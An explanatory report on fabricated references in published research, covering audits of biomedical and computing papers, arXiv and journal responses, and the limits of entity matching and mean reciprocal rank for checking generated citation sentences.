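Topaz also led a study of published papers, after an invented reference nearly got into one of his own. He told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference, but that the journal's editor still queried one, which turned out to be false. His team published its results in May 2026 as a letter to *The Lancet* titled *Fabricated citations*.

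Researchers examined 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. These papers contain 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The researchers checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier and left out the other 23%.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. It ran the mismatches through several filters to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team called a reference fabricated if its title was in none of them, and a reference error if the title existed but the identifier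 belonged to another paper.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Reviews have longer reference lists, which explains at least some of the difference.

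Of the references the program flagged, 91% were fabricated. If the same rate applies to the final list, about 360 of its 4,046 references are real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had tested the approach on 500 records but had published too few details of its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

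### Two very different figures for biomedicine

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in a single month, twice as many as Topaz's team confirmed in three years. Part of the gap arises because those three years include 2023, when invented references were still rare. Comparing rates is fairer. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so if 0.27% of references are invented, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,400 invented ones. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 27 even for roughly the same period.

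The most likely explanation is that the Lancet audit relied on PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another article's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspected that the most blatant inventions were among the references the team left out, and that publishers or PubMed Central had added many of the wrong identifiers through faulty automatic matching.

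This is plausible. The team left out about 28.5 million references, or 11.5 per paper, and the two estimates would agree if 1.2% of those were invented. That would be a high rate, but it is below the 1.91% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for SSRN.

Topaz's team left out doubtful cases, counting only references that passed every filter, so the Lancet figure is close to a minimum. The estimate from the excess, by contrast, can include real works that the databases miss more often than they used to. It is probably nearer to the true scale but much less certain, and it can't identify which individual references are false.

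### Computing conferences

People can check a few conferences far more thoroughly than a whole archive. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They focused on references that mention arXiv or one of these conferences, because good records exist for both. A program flagged at least one such reference in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked these papers by hand.

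Only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers (10%) contained a false reference. The rate was much higher among papers with four or more flags, where 59 of 77 contained one. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, accounted for 154 of the 275, and 105 of those were in the main conference or its companion volume rather than in workshops.

Bienz and colleagues searched the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences for references whose titles do not exist at the place cited. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025. Kim and colleagues report that the GPTZero check of NeurIPS 2025, which supplied Ansari's examples, found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers.

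| Papers | Share with at least one false reference | What counted as false | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, open access, early 2026 | 0.36% | Title in none of four databases; only references with a PubMed identifier | CIDRAP |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | GPTZero's judgement that the reference is fabricated | Kim and colleagues |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | Title not at the cited place, including reworded titles | Bienz and colleagues |
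| EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | No such paper, or a similar paper with at least two main details wrong | Sakai and colleagues |

The two highest figures come from the studies with the broadest definitions, which also count some badly corrupted references. Because the definitions differ, and especially because the biomedical figure leaves out so many references, the figures don't prove that computer scientists are ten times as careless as medical researchers.

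### Causes other than AI

False references existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. They found at least one invalid reference in 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of those from 2025.

Topaz told 林 that the Lancet audit shows that the problem exists but not what causes it. His team names possible causes including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. One group of 11 papers looked like the work of a mill. They appeared in a single surgical journal in 2025, shared two core authors, and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap.

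In both biomedical studies, the rise was steepest in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the gradual spread of chatbots during 2023 and to the 100 to 200 days a paper usually takes to appear. Zhao and colleagues found the same delay on preprint servers, where publication is much faster. They suggest that the rise followed the arrival of tools that search the literature and write references automatically.

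An author can also pick up an invented reference without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. At least two papers have cited it. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, so one false reference can create an entry that makes the invented paper look real. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a false reference doesn't prove that the author who cited it used a language model.

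Bienz and colleagues could not prove it either. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and no paper disclosed using it for references. But one paper contained a genuine reference whose link carried ChatGPT's tracking label, although its authors had acknowledged only help with grammar. Another cited a title that existed only as an unfinished text with empty figures on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

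### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear, but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in these was 4.5 times as high as in accepted manuscripts, presumably because careless papers have other faults too. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the inventions get through.

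Journals catch few of the invented references in preprints. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had lower rates than others, and the least influential tenth had higher rates. Among the journals in between, influence made little difference.

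In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference records without checking them. Most respondents were volunteers, so these percentages are rough. Peer review may still remove some bad papers for other reasons. In the review round that led to EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 24.3% of public submissions, compared with 18.8% of the papers the conference published. However, most of the flags in both groups would have been false alarms, and fewer than a fifth of submissions were public.

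Some organisers have begun to run automatic checks before review to catch invented references. The ICLR conference checked its 2026 submissions this way and rejected papers with confirmed invented references without sending them to reviewers. But the conference also reported many false alarms, according to Kim and colleagues. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that the journals already used automatic tools and had found no invented references in their published papers.

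### Bans and rejections

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check language model output in their papers. He said that authors who sign a paper each take full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced (FlowingData, 2026). If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, arXiv bans its authors for a year. After that, arXiv accepts their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which 404 Media quotes, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary.

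Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* quotes a reaction to the rule in its headline. A leftover chatbot remark leaves little doubt. An invented reference is weaker evidence because the author may have copied it from Google Scholar, though that would still mean the author never opened the cited paper.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. 闻 (2026) reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, while submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold. Gault (2026) reports that moderators could not keep up. The limit should give them more time for each manuscript, but it doesn't require anyone to check the references.

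Conferences disagree with some of their own members about penalties. Sakai and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the ACL's conferences should not punish authors for false references alone. They wanted authors to have checking tools before submission and to correct mistakes afterwards, partly because reviewers had accepted the papers for their contributions. The ACL still rejected papers it had already accepted.

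### Should journals retract?

When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They wrote that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

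David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper should depend on how it uses the invented reference. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper when its conclusions rest on invented references. He pointed to one article on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were false. If only one or two incidental references are invented, he thinks a public correction may be enough, since many are probably honest mistakes by authors who trusted a tool.

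Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all 2,810 papers the audit flagged, apart from any false alarms. Topaz's approach would probably spare most of the 2,564 that contain only one or two fabricated references, but somebody would first have to read each paper to see what the reference supports. The audit did not do this, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" for that reason.

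Publishers have mostly avoided a fixed rule for handling fabricated references. Taylor & Francis sends papers with doubtful references back to the authors, and usually rejects a paper if those references make up more than a small share of the list or undermine the paper as a whole. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which is for the author's institution to judge.

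Some journals have retracted papers over invented references. In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain, as 李 and 梅 describe. Its authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to turn into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had apparently started from real papers, and Copilot, which they used only for formatting, replaced them with false ones.

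That article also included an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student after finding invented references and signs that someone had manipulated the peer review. Neither case shows whether a journal would retract an otherwise sound paper over one incidental invented reference.

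## Can matching entities against the source paper catch false statements?

*Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents* (Luu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciGen, a language model that writes a sentence about how one scientific paper relates to another. A research search engine could use these sentences to explain how a new paper builds on ones the reader already knows. The user supplies both papers, so SciGen doesn't need to invent a reference, but it can still describe the papers wrongly.

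SciGen builds on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Luu and colleagues took the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 4.8 million abstracts and paragraphs from scientific papers. They then collected 622,000 sentences with exactly one citation each from 154,000 computer science papers, and trained the model to write each sentence from the text of the citing and cited papers. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, but the papers average about 5,300 tokens, so the model received only 450 from each. Among the passages they tried, the citing paper's introduction and the cited paper's abstract worked best.

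The generated sentences were usually grammatical and on topic, but some contained popular terms that did not fit the papers. For example, some mentioned a CNN (convolutional neural network) when the paper used an LSTM (long short-term memory), which is a different neural network design. To catch these errors, Luu and colleagues compared the entities in each generated sentence with those in the cited paper.

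### Listing a paper's entities

They extracted the entities with DyGIE++, a program trained on SciERC, a set of 500 abstracts of AI papers in which people had marked the entities by hand. Berezin and Batura (2023), in *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained their own program on the same abstracts. They report that SciERC contains 8,089 entities of six types, including tasks, methods and metrics.

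Extraction is unreliable. DyGIE++ took useful terms such as "bucket selection" from the abstract of a paper about similarity search on graphics processors, but its list begins with the word "it". Berezin and Batura's program reached an F1 score of only 0.51, where 1 would mean that it found every entity, gave each the right type and marked nothing else. Extraction mistakes carry over into the comparison, because the check can't compare an entity that the program missed.

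Luu and colleagues sorted the cited paper's entities by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This score is high for terms that are frequent in one document but rare in others. A common version is

tf-idf = tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the term. Suppose a paper in a collection of 154,000 uses "model" 30 times and "pinyin", a way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, 12 times. If 150,000 of the papers contain "model" and only 300 contain "pinyin", "model" scores 30 × ln(154,000/150,000), or about 0.8, and "pinyin" scores 12 × ln(154,000/300), or about 75. "Pinyin" therefore comes far higher in the list, and it is also the better clue to what the paper is about. The order matters because SciGen writes several candidate sentences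 and prefers those whose entities stand near the top.

### Matching names that are not identical

A program that accepted only identical names would treat "LSTM" and "LSTMs" as different entities. Luu and colleagues therefore used Python's difflib module, which measures how similar two strings are, and set the threshold for a match at 0.7.

The documentation for Python's *difflib* gives the score for two strings as 2M/T, where T is their total number of characters and M is the number of characters in the shared runs the program finds. It finds the longest unbroken shared run first, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of it until it finds no more.

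"GPT-2" and "GPT-3" share only the run "GPT-", so M is 4, T is 10 and the score is 0.8. The check therefore treats two different models as the same entity. For "CNN" and "convolutional neural network", M is 3 and T is 31, which gives 0.19 if the program ignores case and zero if it doesn't. Either way, the check fails to match a name with its abbreviation. The table shows other pairs, all scored in lower case.

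| Generated sentence | Cited paper | M | T | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | LSTM | 4 | 9 | 0.89 | Match, correct |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 4 | 10 | 0.80 | Match, wrong |
| unsupervised learning | supervised learning | 19 | 40 | 0.95 | Match, wrong |
| metformin | phenformin (another diabetes drug) | 7 | 19 | 0.74 | Match, wrong |
| CNN | RNN | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | No match, correct |
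| CNN | convolutional neural network | 3 | 31 | 0.19 | No match, wrong |

Python's documentation gives a rule of thumb that a score above 0.6 means a close match. At that threshold, the check would have accepted "CNN" in a sentence about a paper on RNNs (recurrent neural networks), the family to which LSTMs belong. A threshold of 0.85 would separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, but would still treat supervised and unsupervised learning as a match. No threshold gets every pair in the table right, because similar spelling is only a rough guide to whether two names refer to the same thing. The score can also depend on which string comes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but reversing the order gives 0.5.

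### Giving the model the list

Luu and colleagues also used the entities as input. Without them, SciGen's sentences tended to leave out specific names, such as those of models and datasets, which often appear only after a paper's abstract and introduction. So they replaced the cited paper's abstract with a list of up to 100 items. The entities from the abstract came first, followed by the single words from the whole paper with the highest tf-idf scores.

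This raised SciGen's BLEU score from 9.92 to 13.41. BLEU rates a generated text from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a human-written text. A list of single words without entities scored 13.17, so most of the gain seems to come from the paper's distinctive vocabulary, and extracting entities adds little.

A higher BLEU score does not mean that more of the sentences are true. Suppose the human-written sentence is "metformin did not lengthen the lives of old mice". The false sentence "metformin did lengthen the lives of old mice" uses only words from the original, and six of its seven pairs of neighbouring words also appear there. "The drug had no effect on how long aged animals survived" is true but shares only the word "the" with the original.

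The human-written sentence may also be a poor standard for comparison. For one paper on energy use in mobile networks, the real citing sentence is only a remark that a proof is similar to that of Theorem 1 in the cited paper. A generated sentence that correctly described the cited paper's main result would share almost no words with that remark.

In two collections of summaries of BBC articles, BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had correlations of only 0.14 and 0.12 with people's judgements of whether the summaries were factual (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*). *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that a summary with a lot of hallucinated content can also score highly on ROUGE, a similar measure.

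Two of SciGen's developers also judged 50 sentences from each of two versions, checking the full papers when the abstracts gave too little information. They rated 11 sentences correct from the version that received the abstract, and 13 from the version that received the list of single words and also ranked the candidates. That difference could easily be chance, although the second version's BLEU score was more than a third higher, at 13.50 compared with 9.92.

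### Entity precision and recall

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned entity matching into a score for generated summaries. Entity precision is the share of the entities in the generated text that also occur in the source:

precision = matched entities / all entities in the generated text

They measured recall against a summary that a person had written, but later researchers have also measured it against the source:

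recall = matched entities / all entities in the source

If a summary names four entities and three of them are among the 50 in the paper, its precision is 75% and its recall is 6%. Precision is the relevant measure for false statements. Low recall is normal, because a short text can't name everything in a long one.

Nan and colleagues count a name of several words as a match if any of its words, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. This rule matches "Harvard University" to "Harvard", but it also accepts some invented names. "Nigel Goldsmith", which a system wrote in a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, would count as a match because the surname occurs in the source.

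In one study, only about 79% of the entities in human-written summaries of BBC articles occurred in the articles, so models trained on these summaries were learning to add names. When the model was retrained without the examples that contained an unmatched entity, about a third of the total, its precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. Both figures come from articles whose human-written summaries contained no unmatched entities, which makes the test easier than ordinary use.

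In *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature*, Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tried to raise precision by training models on each article together with a list of its entities and three related statements from medical databases. For the pair "iron" and "anemia", for example, one database contains a statement about anaemia caused by too little iron in the diet. The table gives entity precision for the five models, averaged over PubMed papers and texts assembled from PubMed abstracts.

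| Model | Trained on articles only (%) | Trained with entities and medical facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 55.1 | 53.3 |
| BART | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Pegasus | 33.8 | 48.4 |
| BigBird | 34.3 | 48.6 |
| LED | 59.4 | 63.7 |

Precision improved for four of the five models, but even in the best case more than a third of the entities had no match in the source. Precision rose but ROUGE scores fell for BART, BigBird and LED, which is another sign that word overlap differs from agreement with the source.

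Models such as BART learn by filling in hidden words, which are usually chosen at random. Berezin and Batura, working with about 216,000 arXiv papers, hid scientific entities instead so that the model would pay more attention to them. After both versions had learned to write abstracts, the new one had an entity precision of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary one. Recall was almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.38.

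The 93% figure does not mean that 93% of the statements in these abstracts are true, or even that 7% of the terms are invented. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, Xiao and Carenini (2022) used the same collection of arXiv papers and built a model that could copy whole entities from the source. Its precision was 56.88%, compared with 52.70% for an ordinary model, but the papers' original abstracts scored only 39.12% on the same measure.

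Authors hardly ever invent names in abstracts of their own papers, so most of these mismatches must come from the measurement. Xiao and Carenini used a general-purpose program to recognise entities, which may handle scientific terms and notation badly. The collection also leaves out everything after a paper's conclusion. On PubMed papers, where the authors' abstracts scored 70.93%, the copying model raised precision only from 67.03% to 68.91%. These scores can help compare two models on the same papers with the same software, but they don't measure the share of false statements.

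### True terms that matching rejects

Cao and colleagues measured how often an entity that is missing from the source is still true. They had the model BART summarise 800 BBC articles and labelled all 2,838 entities in the summaries by hand, searching the web when necessary.

| Entities in the summaries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follow from the article | 1,921 | 67.69% |
| Do not follow from the article, but true | 441 | 15.54% |
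| Do not follow from the article, and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.83% |
| Come from the article, but the summary misuses them | 55 | 1.94% |

Rejecting every entity that doesn't follow from the article would remove 862 entities, 51% of them correct. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

Cao and colleagues also tested a simple check that looks for each entity in the article. It was right 92.93% of the time about whether an entity followed from the article, but only 81.25% of the time about whether it was true. They left out the 55 misused entities, which makes the check look more accurate than it is, because a name that the summary takes from the article and uses wrongly will pass.

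Their own method used two probabilities: that a model generates the entity from the rest of the summary alone, and that it does so when it also has the article. If the article makes a name no more likely, the name is probably wrong. A classifier using both probabilities correctly judged whether an entity was true 90.95% of the time. However, the method depends on what the model learned in training, so it is less likely to help with a little-known method or gene.

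For scientific citations, rejecting a true entity that is absent from the cited paper is often the right decision. But a citing sentence also describes the paper that contains it. In one sentence from SciGen's data, the citing paper uses the log-likelihood ratio, a statistical measure, to extract terms from chat logs because the cited paper had found that this measure gives better results. The chat logs belong to the citing paper, so a check against the cited paper alone would reject "chat logs" even though the term is correct. Checking against both papers would avoid this, but a sentence that wrongly attributes the citing paper's method to the cited paper could then pass.

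The check may also reject terms because it compares them with too little text. Luu and colleagues extracted entities from abstracts, so a correctly named dataset from the experiments section might have no match. Synonyms cause the same problem as abbreviations. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share few letters.

### False statements that pass

The most serious weakness of entity matching is that it ignores how a sentence connects its entities. "LSTMs outperform CNNs on this task" and "CNNs outperform LSTMs on this task" contain the same entities, so they get the same score. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a summary gave Swansea as the location of a power station, but the article mentions Swansea only as the place a man comes from. Nan and colleagues wrote that false relations are much harder to identify than invented names, and left them to future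 work. SciERC also contains relations between entities, which gave Luu and colleagues a possible remedy, but they found too many errors when they inspected the extracted relations.

Negation passes for the same reason, as with the false sentence about metformin in Hale and Brandt's fictitious study.

Numbers are hard to match because authors write the same number in different ways. Nan and colleagues ignored dates, times and numerals, since "1,200", "1.2 thousand" and "twelve hundred" would look like different entities. A summary could therefore change a trial's size from 60 patients to 600 without affecting its entity precision. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, treated false quantities as a separate problem and built a program to check them.

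Overgeneralising can even improve the score. Suppose a model writes "the drug lowers blood pressure in men with type 2 diabetes" and the paper uses "T2D" throughout. The check finds no match for "type 2 diabetes" and counts it against the sentence. If the model writes only "the drug lowers blood pressure", the mismatch disappears, although the statement now covers everyone. Some of SciGen's sentences, such as "This work is an extension of the paper", were so vague that they contained no scientific entity for a check to reject.

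SciGen also generated a statement that two text collections from a cited paper "were used for training" and two others for evaluation. The citing paper analyzed how words such as "however" connect sentences, and it involved no model training. "Training" and "evaluation" are so common in computer science that a check for unusual terms would probably not flag them.

Familiar terms can mislead people too. Luu and colleagues replaced the cited papers in real citing sentences with random papers from the same field, language technology. Researchers in the field, judging from the abstracts, still rated 45.8% of the mismatched sentences correct, compared with 72.1% of sentences paired with the right papers.

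### Newer entity checks

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to overcome some of these weaknesses. Their method checks answers that a model has written with the help of retrieved documents. It was designed for general questions, but could also compare a sentence with passages from a paper. For each name, number or noun phrase in the answer, a program finds the most relevant passage and calculates three scores:

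- spelling, which is 1 if the term occurs in the passage and otherwise depends on how many words they share
- meaning, which is the cosine similarity of their embeddings
- numbers, which is the count of numbers that occur in both, divided by the count of different numbers in either

If the answer contains the numbers 120 and 60 and the passage contains 120 and 50, they share one of three distinct numbers, so the third score is 0.33. The program adds the scores, weighted by type of term, so numerical agreement counts most for numbers. It subtracts points if it finds signs of a contradiction, such as conflicting dates.

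The embeddings should help with synonyms and abbreviations, and the third score covers the numbers that Nan and colleagues left out. But that score compares sets of numbers without regard to what they measure, so "40 men aged 60" and "60 men aged 40" match completely.

Jia and colleagues point out that a matching term does not prove that the passage supports the answer. They therefore repeat the calculation after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the best passage, and distrust any match whose score then drops sharply. This can expose accidental matches, but changing punctuation would not expose a statement that reverses the relation between two entities. A true detail, such as the dose of a drug, might also look doubtful if the paper mentions it only once and the program removes that passage.

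The final version uses these scores to train a language model that marks unsupported entities directly. With Llama 2 13B, it reached an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. That is a good result for answers to general questions, but it does not give an error rate for sentences that cite a paper.

Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, tested several checks on stories that a model had written from research papers for different audiences. They applied each check to the same stories and examined the results by hand. The simplest check treated every capitalised word as an entity. It rejected "AI" when the paper had only "Artificial Intelligence".

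A check limited to the names of people and organisations was the most stable. It caught invented authors and institutions, the most frequent hallucinations in these stories, and did not flag metaphors. But it missed false scientific claims, invented datasets and unsupported statements about causes.

Argese and colleagues also combined matching technical terms with searching the paper for similar sentences. This version rejected a harmless comparison between a system called HERMES and the Greek god Hermes. In the same story, it accepted "flash memory (FM)-based segmentation", although the paper used FM to mean "foundation models". Looser settings would have let more errors through, stricter ones would have rejected more good text, and the researchers found no setting that worked reliably. They report no error rates, so their comparison doesn't show how often the checks fail.

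### Why use it anyway?

Entity matching needs no large language model, so a program can run it on every sentence of a draft. Argese and colleagues kept their check on names partly because it avoided costly calls to an outside model, but they gave it a weight of only 10% in their overall score because it is so limited.

The check also identifies the term that caused the problem, such as rapamycin in a sentence about Hale and Brandt's study, so the author knows which word to correct. A similarity score for the whole sentence does not identify the term.

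How well entity matching works depends on which errors a model makes. In the BBC summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled, 421 of the 476 faulty entities (88%) did not follow from the article, and a simple search is likely to find these. But the labels covered single entities, so they would not include a false statement in which every entity was right. The summaries also came from BART, an old model. When newer chatbots overgeneralise a study's results, they usually use the study's own terms, so entity matching can't detect the error.

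## Does ranking candidate sentences by mean reciprocal rank make them more accurate?

SciGen can write many sentences about the same two papers, so a program has to choose one to show the reader. Luu and colleagues had the program compare the entities in each sentence with those of the cited paper and keep the sentence with the highest mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Researchers normally use MRR to test search systems.

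### Scoring a search system

A search system returns a list of results for each query. The reciprocal rank of that list is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. It is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second place, and 0 if the list contains no correct result. MRR is the average over all queries:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

where n is the number of queries and each r is the position of the first correct result for one query. Suppose a researcher searches for three papers:

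| Paper wanted | Position in the results | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced LSTMs | 1 | 1.0 |
| The paper that introduced BLEU | 2 | 0.5 |
| A little-known paper on chat logs | 10 | 0.1 |

The MRR is 1.6/3, or 0.53. Its reciprocal, 1.9, is the harmonic mean of the three papers' positions, which depends mostly on the results near the top. Their average position is 4.3. If the paper on chat logs fell from position 10 to position 100, the average position would rise to 34.3, while the MRR would only drop to 0.50.

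*Reciprocal Rank*, a summary of the measure from TREC, a long-running US programme for testing search systems, notes that a system gets no credit for finding several correct answers or for indicating that it has no answer. MRR therefore suits searches with one right answer, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use it in *What Should I Cite?* to score programs that find papers to cite.

### Turning the score into a way of choosing

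For each pair of papers, SciGen generates many candidate sentences by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from only the most likely ones. The cited paper's entities are listed in order of tf-idf, and each entity in a candidate that matches one on the list gets the reciprocal of its position as its rank score. The average uses only this list and covers the entities in a sentence rather than a set of queries.

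Suppose the cited paper's list is, in order, LSTM, sequence labelling, CoNLL-2003 (a collection of news text with the names marked) and word embeddings. A sentence that mentions LSTM and CoNLL-2003 has reciprocal ranks of 1 and 1/3, which add up to 1.333. There are at least three reasonable choices for what to divide this sum by to get an average.

| Entities in the sentence | Divided by matched entities | Divided by length of the list | Divided by all entities in the sentence |
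|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| LSTM, CNN | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| LSTM, CoNLL-2003 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| All four from the list | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

If the program divides by the number of matched entities, the sentence that mentions only LSTM gets a perfect score, the one that also mentions CoNLL-2003 scores lower, and a sentence that mentions all four entities scores lowest. If the program divides by the length of the list, the order reverses.

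Luu and colleagues describe the rule in words but give no formula. They keep the candidate with the "highest mean reciprocal rank of matched entities", which most naturally means dividing by the number of matches. But they also say the ranking should reward sentences that cover more of the important entities, and dividing by the number of matches does the opposite. Dividing by the length of the entity list would fit that aim. The two versions can choose different sentences from the same candidates, so anyone reusing the method has to decide between them first.

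Luu and colleagues added the ranking because of a stray "CNN" in a sentence about a paper that used LSTMs, but neither version penalises that error. In the table, adding "CNN" doesn't change the score under either rule, because an entity without a match drops out of the sum. Only dividing by the number of all entities in the sentence lowers the score, from 1.0 to 0.5. A sentence whose only entity is CNN would score zero under any of the rules, so the ranking can still remove the worst cases.

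The order of the list also matters a great deal, because an entity in first place is worth 1 and an entity in 50th place only 0.02. A single mistake at the top can therefore decide the result. For example, the list for the paper on similarity search begins with the word "it". If the extraction program also marked "it" as an entity in a candidate sentence and found no other match, that sentence would get a perfect score, because the total is divided by the number of matches.

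### What the ranking changed

Luu and colleagues compared versions of SciGen with and without ranking. Both versions in the table received the citing paper's introduction. The last two columns give BLEU scores for only the test examples from language technology.

| Input from the cited paper | BLEU, no ranking | BLEU, ranking | Language technology, no ranking | Language technology, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
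| List of single words | 13.17 | 13.50 | 16.75 | 15.10 |
| List of entities and words | 13.41 | 13.16 | 13.42 | 14.47 |

On the full test set, ranking slightly raised the score for the version with single words and slightly lowered it for the version with entities. In language technology, ranking lowered the score for single words and raised it for entities, and both changes were larger. Ranking also raised the score of a third version, which received the citing paper's abstract and the list of entities, from 13.10 to 13.28. This mixture of small gains and losses indicates that ranking does not reliably pick better sentences.

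Even if the BLEU gains had been consistent, they would be weak evidence of accuracy. Luu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between SciGen's BLEU scores and researchers' judgements of whether the sentences were correct.

Their best evidence comes from the 100 sentences that two of them judged, using the full papers where necessary. The two judged the sentences separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

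| Version | Correct | Too vague, but not incorrect | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited paper's abstract, no ranking | 11 | 7 | 32 |
| List of single words, with ranking | 13 | 6 | 31 |

The gain in correct sentences is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +21. Luu and colleagues would have had to judge about 1,800 sentences from each version to reliably detect a real difference of four points.

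The comparison also changes both the input and the ranking, so even a large difference would not have shown which one caused it. Luu and colleagues did not judge by hand a version that received the list of words but had no ranking, which would have been the obvious comparison.

The full texts made more difference than the ranking did. Thirty-seven language technology researchers, who saw only the abstracts of the two papers, rated 64% of the sentences from the version with the abstract as correct. The two developers rated 22% correct, or 36% counting vague sentences. The developers judged different sentences on a stricter scale, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a judge who sees only an abstract can easily miss a false claim about the rest of a paper.

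### How much could a perfect choice gain?

Luu and colleagues also tested an ideal ranker. They had SciGen write 20 sentences for each pair of papers and kept the one with the highest BLEU score against the real citing sentence. This raised BLEU to 19.50, at least six points above the score of any version usable in practice. The largest gain from MRR ranking on the full test set was 0.33 points.

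A working system can't use the ideal ranker, because the ranker needs the human-written sentence that the system is meant to replace. The experiment shows that the candidates differ considerably and that ranking by mean reciprocal rank rarely finds the ones closest to what the author wrote. It doesn't show how many of the candidates are true. Even if all 20 made the same claim, some would share more words with the original by luck, and the ideal ranker would pick those.

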